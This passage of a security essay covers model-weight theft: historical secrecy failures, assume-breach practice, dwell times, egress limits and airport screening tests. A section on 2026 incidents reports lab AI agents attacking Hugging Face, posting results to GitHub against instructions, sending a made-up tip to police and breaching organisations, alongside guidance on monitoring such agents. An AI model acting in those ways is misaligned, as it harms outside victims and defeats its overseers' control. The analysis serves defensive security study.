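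The Soviet test came about four years after the American one. By the committee's and Holloway's estimates, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly to between five and a half and seven and a half years. The extra time would have been valuable, particularly if, as some historians believe, the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve the invasion of South Korea in 1950. But nobody has estimated that secrecy would have kept the bomb from the Soviet Union permanently.

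A thief who steals model weights has less left to do than the Soviets had after stealing atomic secrets. Fuchs gave them a description of the bomb, but they still needed mines, reactors and factories to build one. Weights are the finished product, and a thief can check that they work by running them, without a second spy to confirm them. Security that delays a theft by a year may therefore set back a thief with enough computing power more than it would have set back the Soviet bomb project.

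### Walker sells the Navy's keys

The US Navy's cipher machines were probably too strong for Soviet codebreakers, but John Walker sold the Soviets the keys. He began in 1967 or early 1968 and was able to continue after he retired in 1976 because he had by then recruited a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who also handled cipher material. According to Station HYPO, a naval history site, Walker left keys for one machine, the KW-7, in the Virginia countryside in January 1968. That month, North Korea captured the USS *Pueblo*, which had KW-7s aboard. As with Enigma, the changing keys were supposed to make a captured machine useless.

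On paper, the keys were well protected by NSA rules for storing and handling them and by background checks on the people who used them. But Walker later said, according to The Independent, that the discount store Kmart had better security than the Navy. Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* introduces a thesis by Laura Heath, a US Army major, on how these protections failed. She found that the background checks were cursory and that far too many people had access. She also found that the audits could not have detected illicit copying even in theory, because an auditor could confirm that every key list was in its safe but not whether anyone had photographed it.

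By the early 1970s, there were signs that American secrets were leaking. Soviet intelligence ships kept appearing at the right place and time to watch American exercises and weapons tests. The Soviets reacted with surprising calm to naval operations near their coasts, and their ships and submarines improved faster than American analysts had expected. Rich Haver, a leading analyst of the Soviet Navy, sometimes wondered privately whether American communications were secure, but he had no proof. Investigators usually decided that someone had talked in public or that the Soviets had pieced together a pattern from supply movements.

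The spying lasted about 17 years and ended only because Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI, fearing that he would draw one of their daughters into it. Even then, the Navy was slow to accept how much it had lost. A month after the arrests in May 1985, its chief, Admiral James Watkins, said that the Navy had the problem "bounded". That summer, a KGB defector said that Walker had enabled the Soviets to decipher more than a million messages, or about 160 a day.

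The damage is still hard to assess, because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought the war in which those messages would have mattered most. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, quoted by USNI News (2014), concluded that the Soviets had made significant gains in naval warfare. Smith thinks many messages were months old when the Soviets read them, and that the worst damage came from what they learned about American technology and plans. He also wonders whether the leak explains why American commandos found the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam empty, though he admits that Hanoi may have had its own sources. Once people know about a leak, they are tempted to blame it for every earlier failure, much as the Germans blamed radar.

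### Why the warnings failed

Faith in their cipher machines led the Germans and Americans to make different mistakes. German cryptographers overestimated Enigma because they underestimated how much effort the enemy would put into breaking it. When they reviewed the machine after conquering Poland, they found a real weakness in how operators sent the message settings. But exploiting it would have taken a special machine or a long run on punch-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had gone to such trouble. *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) argues that the German military could not imagine a government spending as much on codebreaking as Britain and America did. The NSA was probably right about its machines, but they offered no protection against a man with access to the keys. An AI lab could make either mistake, by underestimating what a state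 would spend to steal its weights or by building excellent defences around weights that hundreds of employees can reach.

Smith lists **inquiries by the people responsible for the cipher** as one of several causes, though he thinks the most important may have been that the Germans simply wanted to believe Enigma was secure. An organisation chart in an official history from the Naval History and Heritage Command shows that one admiral was responsible for German naval ciphers, their security and the interception of enemy signals. Smith suspects this biased the inquiries, and that the NSA may have had the same bias about systems it had approved. This is plausible, but neither version of his article cites direct evidence that anyone suppressed a finding.

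The kind of inquiry probably mattered at least as much. In July 1944, the German Navy asked Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein, who had never worked on Enigma, to investigate its security. Within six months he found a way to break it using a short stretch of known text. He tried to attack the cipher, whereas the navy's earlier investigators had looked for other explanations of the clues. Army cryptanalysts had wanted to try something similar on their own side's messages, but the Army never let them see any.

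In *Delusions of Intelligence*, Rebecca Ratcliff writes that numerous internal investigations all certified the German ciphers as secure. Such a record is reassuring only if the investigations had a real chance of finding a break. Suppose an admiral thinks there is a 20% chance that the enemy has broken his cipher. If an inquiry always clears a sound cipher but also clears a broken one 95% of the time, a clearance should lower his estimate only to 19%. Four such clearances, even if independent, should lower it only to 17%. If a serious test attack would succeed against a broken cipher 70% of the time, a single failed attack should lower his estimate from 20% to 7%.

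**Compartmentalisation** kept the Germans from putting their clues together. The Army captured decrypted Enigma messages in 1939, but one officer refused to show them to his counterpart at the Armed Forces cipher office, whom he disliked. Meyer believes the Navy never learned of this evidence and the Armed Forces office never learned of the agent's warning from Washington. He blames a 1940 order from Hitler that restricted who could know secrets. An officer who had seen both the messages and the warning would have had much stronger evidence than anyone had that Enigma was compromised.

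But compartments also protected the Allies. Captured Polish officers admitted that their country had read Enigma before the war, but they had been too senior to know how, so the Germans never learned what to fix. Strict limits on who knows what similarly make a lab's weights harder to steal, but they may also keep an engineer who sees an odd data transfer from hearing that a rival's new model looks suspiciously like the lab's own.

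Organisations were **reluctant to admit failure** partly out of pride, but mostly because of the expense and disruption. Smith thinks the expense of replacing the US Navy's ciphers worldwide would have been "staggering", and that nobody could have justified it without hard evidence. The Navy's reluctance was more reasonable than it looks, because Walker and Whitworth would have handed over the new keys too. In Germany, proposals to change an Army cipher met strong protests. When cryptanalysts warned in 1942 that all the Army's hand ciphers were breakable, the signals staff replied that Germany had won all its battles so far using them.

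### Secrets that held

These cases are famous because the protection failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often confidence in a secret is misplaced. The British also trusted a cipher machine, Typex, and historians would now call that complacency if the Germans had broken it. German troops captured several of the machines at Dunkirk, without their rotors, but German cryptanalysts had no success against Typex and apparently consoled themselves that Enigma was unbreakable too.

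Ultra, the Allied name for intelligence from broken German ciphers, is the best-known secret that was kept. Thousands of people worked on it, yet Germany never established during the war that its ciphers had been broken, and the public learned of Ultra only in the 1970s, according to the US National Archives. The Allies limited naval Ultra to a handful of senior officers and sent it in a totally secure cipher. They also had some luck. Meyer thinks the secret was close to exposure for five and a half years, and that questioning a few more prisoners might have revealed it.

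Britain kept Ultra, its intelligence from decrypted enemy messages, secret from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, passed decrypted messages to the Soviets. The Soviet Union also penetrated the Manhattan Project, but there is no good evidence that Germany or Japan did. Whether a secret was kept therefore depends on which attacker we consider, and RAND's security levels are likewise defined by the attackers a system can withstand.

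The record also omits thefts that nobody discovered, which makes security look better than it was. The public learned of Theodore Hall's spying half a century later, in 1995, and only because the US government released decrypted Soviet messages. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research said in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that most attacks by states are never detected. His evidence was that most targets on leaked NSA lists had never appeared in public reports. The lists don't fully support his claim, because some of those attacks may have failed, and some victims may have found the intruder and kept quiet.

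These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The British experience shows that a navy can discover and replace a broken cipher during a war, which is more useful to know than a guess at the failure rate. After heavy convoy losses in March 1943, the Allies examined their own naval cipher, correctly concluded that the Germans were reading it, and changed it in June. They weren't especially quick, since Dönitz had been using information from British messages since late 1941, and they had the great advantage of reading his messages too.

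### Would they have acted differently?

Nobody seems to have started these operations because they were confident of keeping them secret. The leaders of the Manhattan Project thought they were racing Germany and would surely have built the bomb even if they had known about Fuchs. After the war, Groves predicted that the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to catch up, but this was largely because he thought it lacked uranium and industrial skill. The US Navy could not have run a worldwide fleet without radio, and Dönitz needed it too, to gather his U-boats around a convoy. If he had known that his cipher was broken, he would presumably have changed it and sent the U-boats out again. This fits the argument that labs will build the same models however secure they feel.

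The clearest harm from German confidence in Enigma was the delay in fixing it. By February 1943, a factory was ready to produce a new Enigma wheel with adjustable notches, one of several changes that Meyer thinks could have ended Allied codebreaking. Officials put off ordering it because they still considered Enigma secure. They eventually ordered 12,000, which were nearly finished when the war ended. This was complacency rather than risk compensation, and it did harm even though the war would have gone on either way.

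Historians disagree about how complacent the Germans remained. Ratcliff's *Search for Security*, a study of the naval inquiries, concludes that the investigators refused to take rather obvious signs seriously. Meyer argues that by 1944 the Germans, especially in the Army and Air Force, were acting as if they knew the Allies were reading Enigma, though they suspected traitors of giving away the keys. They spread messages over more keys, used landlines where they could, and forbade users to send secret information or operational orders by Enigma. These precautions made codebreaking much harder, but according to Ratcliff, Bletchley Park still solved the keys for more than half of the 100,000 or so messages it worked on in March 1944, not counting naval Enigma.

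German commanders took one precaution that resembles risk compensation when they moved their most secret messages from Enigma to a cipher teleprinter. They never doubted the teleprinter, but the Allies were reading it too. The Germans would have sent many of those messages anyway, but if they had doubted the teleprinter as well as Enigma, they could have sent more by courier, as they did with the orders for the Ardennes offensive of December 1944, which surprised the Allies.

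## Do labs prepare to detect and respond to theft?

Frontier developers have published some of their measures for detecting weight theft, but apparently no plan for responding to it. Partial security lets some attackers through, so the damage depends partly on how soon someone notices them and how well the response works.

### Assuming the intruder is inside

Companies traditionally guarded the edge of their network and trusted whatever was inside it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains that this focus on prevention falls short because an attacker who gets past the edge can then move around freely. The guide instead has companies assume that an attacker is already present and that their own network is no more trustworthy than anyone else's. Each person or program gets access only to what it needs, and the system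 checks identities and devices with every request.

The idea is older than the guide. In December 2010, soon after WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables, Debora Plunkett, who ran the NSA's defensive arm, told a security conference that there was "no such thing as 'secure' any more". Fox News reported her saying that the agency had to build its systems assuming that adversaries would get in and that the most sophisticated would go unnoticed. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, thought this was nothing new. He wrote that good security had always had several layers and tried both to minimise breaches and to find out who was behind them.

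Microsoft calls the same approach "assume breach" in *Red Teaming* (2014). It says it adopted the strategy because other organisations were suffering breaches despite every attempt at prevention, not in response to a breach of its own services. Its staff attack its cloud in exercises and practise monitoring, forensics and recovery. According to Shinder's *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper* (2016), the exercises show where detection and response are weak.

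Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* still advises companies to make it harder for attackers to get in, and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter defences. Much of zero trust is itself prevention, applied at each access point inside the network rather than at its edge. A lab could therefore adopt much of zero trust and still be bad at detecting theft.

The chance of a theft is the chance that someone gets in, multiplied by the chance that they finish before anyone stops them. Suppose a lab faces a 10% chance of a break-in each month and never catches an intruder in time. It could cut the monthly chance of theft to 5% by keeping out half the intruders, or by catching half of them before they leave with the weights. But catching intruders would also show the lab that people are breaking in, which it wouldn't learn from prevention alone, even if its weights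 were stolen.

### How long intruders stay

The US Navy learned about John Walker's spying from his former wife, and companies still often learn of a break-in from someone outside the company. The best regular figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates breaches. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that intruders in its 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, whom Mandiant counts among the intruders that try to keep long-term access.

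Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outsider told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the other 14%. Attackers who announce themselves are mostly extortionists, and a thief who wants to use a model quietly has no reason to alert the victim. Excluding the cases in which the attacker told the victim, outsiders gave the first notice about 40% of the time. According to a second-hand summary on longform.social, intruders went undetected for a median of nine days when the victim found them and 25 days when an outsider did.

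These figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and asked Mandiant to investigate. The true median could be higher or lower, since intruders who are never found would raise it and those whom a company's own staff remove within an hour would lower it. High-tech companies were the most frequent targets in 2025, at 17% of the total (Kutscher 2026, *M-Trends 2026*), but frontier labs may well be better defended than most of them. The 122-day figure is more relevant to a lab worried about states, since a state's spies would try to stay hidden.

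Some intruders go undetected for longer than their victims keep logs. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. An investigator called in at the end of such an intrusion would have logs for less than a quarter of it, and might never learn how the intruder got in or what they took in the first ten months. Mandiant notes that companies in this position may have to assume the worst and disclose it. A lab would have to decide whether to treat its weights as stolen without knowing whether they were.

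### Minutes to copy, months to notice

Most stolen secrets lose value once the victim reacts. A bank can cancel a card, and a navy can change its ciphers. But stolen weights keep working, and SecurityWeek notes that thieves can copy them without altering the original file.

Thieves may need very little time. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the lab's outgoing connection can carry one gigabyte a second, copying them takes about 17 minutes when nothing limits the transfer. An alarm in the first minute helps only if somebody answers it and cuts the connection within the next 16, and discovering the theft two weeks later is too late to save that model.

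Limits on outgoing data (egress limits) are important because they restrict how much an attacker can steal even if nobody detects the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The physical cap in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues works this way, so it addresses Plunkett's warning about attackers who go unnoticed.

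A looser limit still gives the lab more time to detect the theft. If an intruder is equally likely to be discovered on any day, the chance that he finishes copying before he is discovered is 2<sup>−*T*/*M*</sup>, where *T* is the number of days he needs and *M* is the median dwell time. The table applies this formula to the one-terabyte model, using Mandiant's medians for all intrusions and for espionage.

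| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Chance of finishing first, if *M* is 14 days | Chance of finishing first, if *M* is 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 61% | 94% |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | Under 1% | 57% |
| 2 gigabytes a day | 500 days | Almost 0% | 6% |

A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would stop nearly all ordinary intruders but fewer than half of the spies. If the lab also found spies twice as fast, their chance of finishing would fall from 57% to 32%. Halving the limit would have the same effect, because only the ratio of *T* to *M* matters. Faster detection helps much more when the transfer is limited; with no limit, halving the time to discovery would achieve practically nothing.

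The table assumes that the thief starts copying on the day he breaks in and has the whole allowance to himself. In practice, he has to find the weights first and share the connection with the lab's customers, which slows the theft, and a long transfer may attract attention. But the best spies will take longer than the median to detect. A thief might also compress the file, so the limit needs a safety margin. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies defences that include making weights harder to compress.

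Labs can't set the limit on outgoing data arbitrarily low, because selling a model means sending its answers out. The SL5 draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and requires other controls where this isn't true. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* gives more reason for hope, because ordinary text compresses much better than weights do. It suggests that a lab could put the strictest limits on its most capable models. A capable model would only answer short questions from a weaker one, which would write the full reply.

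### What a late alarm is worth

Even a late alarm can stop a slow transfer before it finishes, and an incomplete copy of the weights is usually of little use. If the alarm comes after the copying has finished, its main benefit is that the lab can close the route before its next model arrives. In the earlier example of thefts from three successive models, shutting the thief out after the first would prevent 6 of the 7 units of harm. But the lab has to find out how the thief got in, and 90 days of logs may not be enough for that. If the lab resets every password but misses a backdoor in a router, it may feel safer than it did before the theft even though it is no harder to steal from.

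Discovering a theft also lets the lab warn others. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, its likely victims can fix their software sooner, and intelligence services can look for signs that someone is using it. Labs might also recognise a stolen copy if it surfaced. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* studies forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that could help investigators trace a copy to its source.

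American law may not require such a warning. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models seemingly would not count as a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. A theft of weights with no visible victims might not count either. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. This would help spread a warning after somebody had given one.

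Finally, a lab that knows about a theft can change any plan that assumed it was ahead. For example, a lab with a six-month lead might plan to spend three of those months on safety tests. If a rival has the weights, that lead may already be gone. The lab might respond to this news by cutting the tests short, so telling it wouldn't necessarily make everyone safer. But it might also decide that there is little point in rushing to build a stronger model while the thief can still get in.

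### How much of the published security is detection?

RAND's SL3 controls include a version of the assume-breach rule, but RAND's summary doesn't divide the controls into prevention, detection and response. Counting the controls of each kind would be a poor guide anyway, because a single cap on outgoing data may matter more than dozens of rules about who reads the logs.

At SL5, the top of the scale, security plans focus mainly on prevention and containment. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings for running trained models, with strict partitions, one-way data links and mathematical proofs that critical parts behave as designed. RAND thinks developers could build them now with proven technology. Their drawbacks are limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response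 and pilot projects.

Thiergart and colleagues include detection in the SL5 draft. They want organisations to account for the data that leaves, look for unusual traffic patterns and hidden messages, and be ready to respond. These measures only supplement the physical cap, which is reasonable because the defenders don't expect to notice the attackers. Unread alerts would matter much more under a looser cap that only delayed theft.

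Developers' own documents put more emphasis on detection. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls for monitoring and logging from the first stage of training until the model is in use. It also calls for systems that detect and resist attempts to take the weights, and for staff who find and correct improper storage. Those staff would address RAND's example of the forgotten copy. According to the paper, a customer might also be able to reconstruct approximate weights over time through normal use of the model. If that threat proves plausible, the company would need to detect such customers and slow them down or restrict their access.

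Anthropic limits outgoing data, and OpenAI's new monitoring in August 2026 looked for data theft among other things. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes other measures that could accompany such a limit. A lab could let a model server send messages only in reply to incoming requests, so a thief would have to start the exchange from outside. It could also verify the identity of privileged users and cut off a suspect's access quickly. Of the measures in these papers, cutting off access quickly comes closest to a response to theft, but it works only if the thief has not yet taken the weights or comes back after taking them.

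Labs address detection, at least on paper, but it is much harder to tell how good they are at it. They don't seem to publish how long their staff take to respond to an alarm, how far back their logs go, or how often a red team has stolen dummy weights unnoticed. Mandiant advises companies to use red-team tests to measure how quickly they detect and respond to an attack. A lab could publish a rough result without helping a thief much, but it has little commercial reason to publish a bad one.

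### When the labs' own models got out

The public has learned a little about monitoring at the labs from incidents in 2026 in which the labs' own models reached outside systems. The best known is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

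Anthropic took much longer to detect one case. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic said the tip went undetected for 72 days, which puts its discovery at about 28 September. Anthropic's models also breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, and the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). At least three months passed between the earliest of these tests and the disclosure, though Anthropic may have known about the breaches sooner.

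A lab can detect an incident early and still disclose it late. Transformer reports that OpenAI waited at least ten weeks to disclose that another unreleased model had posted its test results on the public site GitHub against instructions. Internally, OpenAI had logged the model's misbehaviour and taken the model down until researchers could control it better. OpenAI also took 84 days to notify Australia about a breach of the country's Medicare portal, but that delay does not establish when OpenAI noticed the breach. Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model, which is closer to a detection delay.

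In a TechRadar opinion piece, the co-founder of Mitiga counts about 30 incidents that four labs disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. Mitiga sells security services, so he has an interest in making the labs' monitoring look poor. The list can't give a typical delay, because it includes only incidents that the labs found and chose to disclose.

OpenAI's week is shorter than Mandiant's 14-day median for all intrusions, and Anthropic's 72 days fall between that and the median for espionage. However, none of these cases was a theft by an outsider, so they could make the labs look better or worse at detecting one than they are.

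The labs may watch the servers that hold their model weights much more closely than their test machines. Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on operational failures, including a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left machines connected to the internet. The models were also running where the lab had put them, so their presence would not have set off an alarm. An outsider breaking in might be easier to spot, although one using a stolen employee password would also look legitimate.

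In other ways, theft is harder to detect. The models interfered with other people's systems, and those people could notice and complain, as Hugging Face did. When someone copies weights, the lab is the only victim that could notice. A professional spy will also try hard to stay hidden, whereas a model that sends false information to the police is bound to attract attention eventually.

In each of these cases, something left the lab's systems that should not have, and in some of them nobody at the lab realised for days or weeks. A thief would also have to get the weights out of the lab's systems. If the labs monitor outgoing traffic from their weight servers no better than they monitored these tests, they would probably notice a quick copy only after it had finished.

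### The day after a theft

The nearest thing to a public plan comes from the US government and concerns a different problem. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for labs whose AI agents misbehave during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices in five stages:

1. Prepare by limiting what agents can reach, running drills and building ways to stop them quickly.
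2. Detect unexpected activity, and keep the monitors out of the agents' reach.
3. Respond by preserving evidence, shutting down the agents involved and revoking any credentials they used.
4. Recover by rebuilding the affected systems and checking that the new controls would have caught the incident.
5. Report to the victims, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

The practices list the copying of model weights as a particular concern. But they apply only when an agent does something that neither its operator nor an adversary instructed it to do, so they don't cover theft by a foreign intelligence service. Much of the advice would still be useful after such a theft, because a lab would need to preserve its logs, find other systems the thief had reached, revoke credentials and replay the attack against its new defences. The exception is shutdown, because the stolen model would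 be running on someone else's computers.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt its main incident-response guide to AI. It is also considering a separate part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, which would be the natural place for advice on stolen weights. Some of the more than 400 participants in the workshop behind the plan warned that automated attacks could unfold faster than human responders can react. Speed is already a problem when copying the weights takes 17 minutes, even without automation.

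No frontier developer appears to have published its own plan for responding to a theft of model weights. Such a plan would cover who decides whether the weights have been stolen, whom the lab warns first, and whether work on the next model stops until investigators have found how the thief got in. Labs may have private plans that cover all of this. Some secrecy would be sensible, since knowing what a lab checks first and how long it takes would help a thief.

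In one online discussion of AI safety plans, a commenter who had worked in formal computer security thought that security strict enough to stop a determined state would more or less shut a company down, so it would be better to work on reducing the harm after a theft. The commenter thought companies were unlikely to do even this, because they would first have to accept that their preventive measures would probably fail. The commenter also recalled telling organisations what their security goals required, hearing them refuse, and then watching them adopt something much weaker and treat it as equivalent.

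Companies' reluctance to concede weakness can't be the whole explanation for the missing plans, because they have admitted to a considerable extent that their prevention can fail. Anthropic, for example, sets out the limits of its ASL-3 standard. The Google DeepMind paper calls for ways to detect theft, which would be pointless if nobody could get to the weights.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. A company can fairly comfortably say that its security standard doesn't cover top-tier spies, since almost nobody expects a private company to stop them. Publishing a plan for losing the weights to a criminal gang or an employee is much less comfortable, because the standard is supposed to stop them. There are also simpler explanations for not publishing one. Lawyers may worry about liability, nobody seems to require a public plan, and managers may think there is little to plan when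 a copy can't be recalled.

OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face attack suggests that a public incident makes a lab more willing to discuss its failures and its response. OpenAI paused some of its training and published a technical report on what went wrong. Labs may likewise publish plans for dealing with theft after the first publicly known theft, which would be too late for the stolen model.

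Stronger security wouldn't remove the need for a plan. Another participant in the same discussion, who was arguing for SL5, took it to mean that a top-priority state operation to steal the weights would have an 80% to 90% chance of failing over two years. That would still leave a lab that met SL5 with a 10% to 20% chance of losing its weights to such an operation. The former security worker thought this estimate was too optimistic for a file in constant use.

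## What do failed airport screening tests show?

Outsiders can't check a lab's estimate of how often its defences would fail, but they have seen some results of undercover tests at American airports. In 2015, testers reportedly got fake explosives or banned weapons past security in 67 of 70 attempts. The results are good evidence that the checkpoints didn't deserve much trust. They are weaker evidence that passengers were in danger, because terrorists weren't bringing down American airliners.

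### When reassurance is worth having

The security writer Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" and for years treated it as a waste. His *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) concedes that it is sometimes worthwhile. He wrote that security is both a reality and a feeling, and that people can be safe without feeling safe or feel safe when they are not.

His main example was a maternity ward that fitted newborns with ankle tags, which set off an alarm if a baby passed through the door. By his figures, kidnappers had taken about one American baby in 375,000, so the tags could prevent very few kidnappings. But the mothers' fear was much greater than the danger, and the tags calmed them when doctors took a baby away for tests. He made a similar case for the National Guard troops who stood in airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

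Reassurance helps in these cases because it brings people's feelings closer to the facts. The same tags would do harm in a ward where the nurses already thought abduction was impossible and had stopped checking visitors. Schneier still thinks that most security theater is a bad trade and that politicians and companies usually use it to avoid the hard work of making people secure.

A lab's board could also overestimate the risk of theft so greatly that it shelves a harmless model. A show of security might then lead to a better decision, but an accurate briefing would do the same without making the board overconfident about the next model.

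### What leaked and what is official

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs or oversees screening at about 450 American airports. It belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose inspector general sends undercover testers through the checkpoints.

The famous 2015 figure was leaked. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) attributed it to officials briefed on the inspector general's findings. A CNN story published by WTVR, *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015), reports that government officials confirmed it. The inspector general withheld the number of tests, the names of the airports and the results from the public summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration’s Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (DHS OIG, 2015).

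In *TSA*, his testimony to Congress as inspector general, Roth (2015) called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across all eight airports. The ABC News story by Fishel and colleagues had mentioned dozens of airports, so it seems to have been wrong about at least that detail. The failure rate is well supported but unofficial. If the 70 attempts were a fair sample, the true rate was probably between 88% and 99%, so chance can't explain the high failure rate.

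Schneier (2015), in *Why are We Spending $7 Billion on TSA?*, was not very surprised and pointed to failures going back to 2003. The table includes two of the earlier results he listed.

| Year | Where the testers went | Failure rate | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Newark | 91% | Schneier's list of public results |
| 2007 | Los Angeles | 75% | Schneier's list of public results |
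| 2015 | Eight airports | 67 of 70, reported as 95% | Leak to ABC News |
| 2017 | Several airports | More than half, perhaps about 80% | Leak to ABC News |
| 2025 | Airports nationwide | Secret | None |

The 2017 figure is the vaguest. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) asked a source familiar with the classified report whether the failure rate was 80%, and the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." DHS OIG (2017) made eight recommendations but officially confirmed only that the testers had found weaknesses in the screeners, their equipment and their procedures.

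Other official findings don't include failure rates. Roth listed covert tests of body scanners in 2011, of access to secure areas in 2012 and of checked-baggage screening in 2014. The 2014 test found no improvement since 2009, although the TSA had spent more than $550 million on baggage screening over that period. The title of a later summary, DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022), suggests the problem continued.

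### What a failure rate measures

A failure rate is the share of attempts in which testers got through, so it depends on who they were and what methods they used. Officials have often blamed the testers for bad results. In 2013, after an undercover agent carried a fake bomb through a pat-down at Newark, the TSA's head, John Pistole, described the department's testers as "super terrorists", according to International Business Times. That defence doesn't work for the 2015 tests. Roth's testers were auditors with no specialised training, as Zenko points out in *How Not to Red Team*, so terrorists who practised might have got through more often.

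Test scores can also overstate how well screeners normally perform if the screeners have been warned what to look for. The DHS inspector general found that the TSA had compromised its covert testing methods (DHS OIG, 2009).

The TSA also runs far more tests of its own. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, analysed about 12,000 of them from the 2017 fiscal year. It compared tests by local airport staff with the same tests by headquarters staff, and concluded that the TSA office responsible could not ensure the quality of its results. That office had also chosen its test scenarios largely by professional judgement, without using the TSA's own assessment of the most likely threats. Running more tests reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for testers who go easy on their colleagues or try the wrong attacks. DHS defended its screening in March 2026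 by saying that the TSA had run over 1,000 red-team tests in a year, but it didn't say how many the screeners had failed.

Even an accurate checkpoint failure rate doesn't measure the rest of the security system. Schneier (2009) argued in *Beyond Security Theater* that the best defences against terrorism, such as investigation, intelligence and emergency response, are largely invisible. Intelligence helped stop a 2006 plot to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives, and passengers overpowered the "shoe bomber", Richard Reid, after he had boarded with explosives in his shoes. Reid would count as a failure in a checkpoint test, although the plane landed safely.

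Roth didn't accept this as an excuse. He called it misleading to suggest that his tests did not reflect aviation security as a whole, and pointed out that 17 of the 19 hijackers of 11 September had been unknown to the intelligence agencies. An attacker whom nobody suspects has already passed the invisible layers when he reaches the checkpoint. Because of the other layers, a 95% failure rate doesn't mean a 95% chance of disaster, but the checkpoint is still necessary.

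### Why weak screening may still help

The failure rate also doesn't count would-be attackers who are deterred from trying. Schneier argued in 2015 that airport security need only be good enough to dissuade someone from building a plot around evading it. An attacker caught with a bomb will be detained and questioned by the FBI, so even a moderate chance of capture should deter a sane terrorist. He thought a 20% failure rate would be acceptable, but 95% was too high.

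How much a weak checkpoint helps depends on who is attacking. Suppose, hypothetically, that it misses 95% of skilled attackers but only 20% of careless ones, and that half the careless ones don't try because they fear being caught. Without a checkpoint, all ten would-be attackers in each row of this table would get through.

| Would-be attackers | Careless ones who get through | Skilled ones who get through | Total |
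|---|---|---|---|
| 9 careless, 1 skilled | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| 5 careless, 5 skilled | 0.5 | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| 10 skilled | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Skilled testers would report a 95% failure rate in every row, but the checkpoint prevents more than 80% of the attacks in the first row and only 5% in the last. Counting attacks can also overstate the checkpoint's benefit. If a skilled attack did 20 times as much harm as a careless one, the checkpoint in the first row would prevent only 31% of the harm.

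The real checkpoints of 2015 may have been worse than this, since they missed testers who had no special skill. But the testers had nothing to fear from arrest, so they may have looked calmer than a real attacker would, and their bombs didn't have to work.

Deterrence depends on what attackers believe. A checkpoint that misses 95% of weapons can still deter people who think it misses 20%, until someone publishes the real figure. DHS therefore has a legitimate reason to keep its results secret, though Schneier suspects that the real reason is sometimes embarrassment. But secrecy may also mislead the officials who decide which other precautions are still necessary.

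### What officials did next

The 2015 results led to changes at the TSA. Roth said that the Homeland Security secretary, Jeh Johnson, summoned the agency's leaders within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary findings and ordered a plan to correct the failures. Johnson also replaced the acting head, and the agency retrained its officers. WEIS Radio reports that the TSA also opened a training academy. The new head, Peter Neffenger, told Congress that retraining alone would not be enough. A post on the blog emptywheel quotes his testimony and describes it as an admission that the TSA had prioritized fast screening over security.

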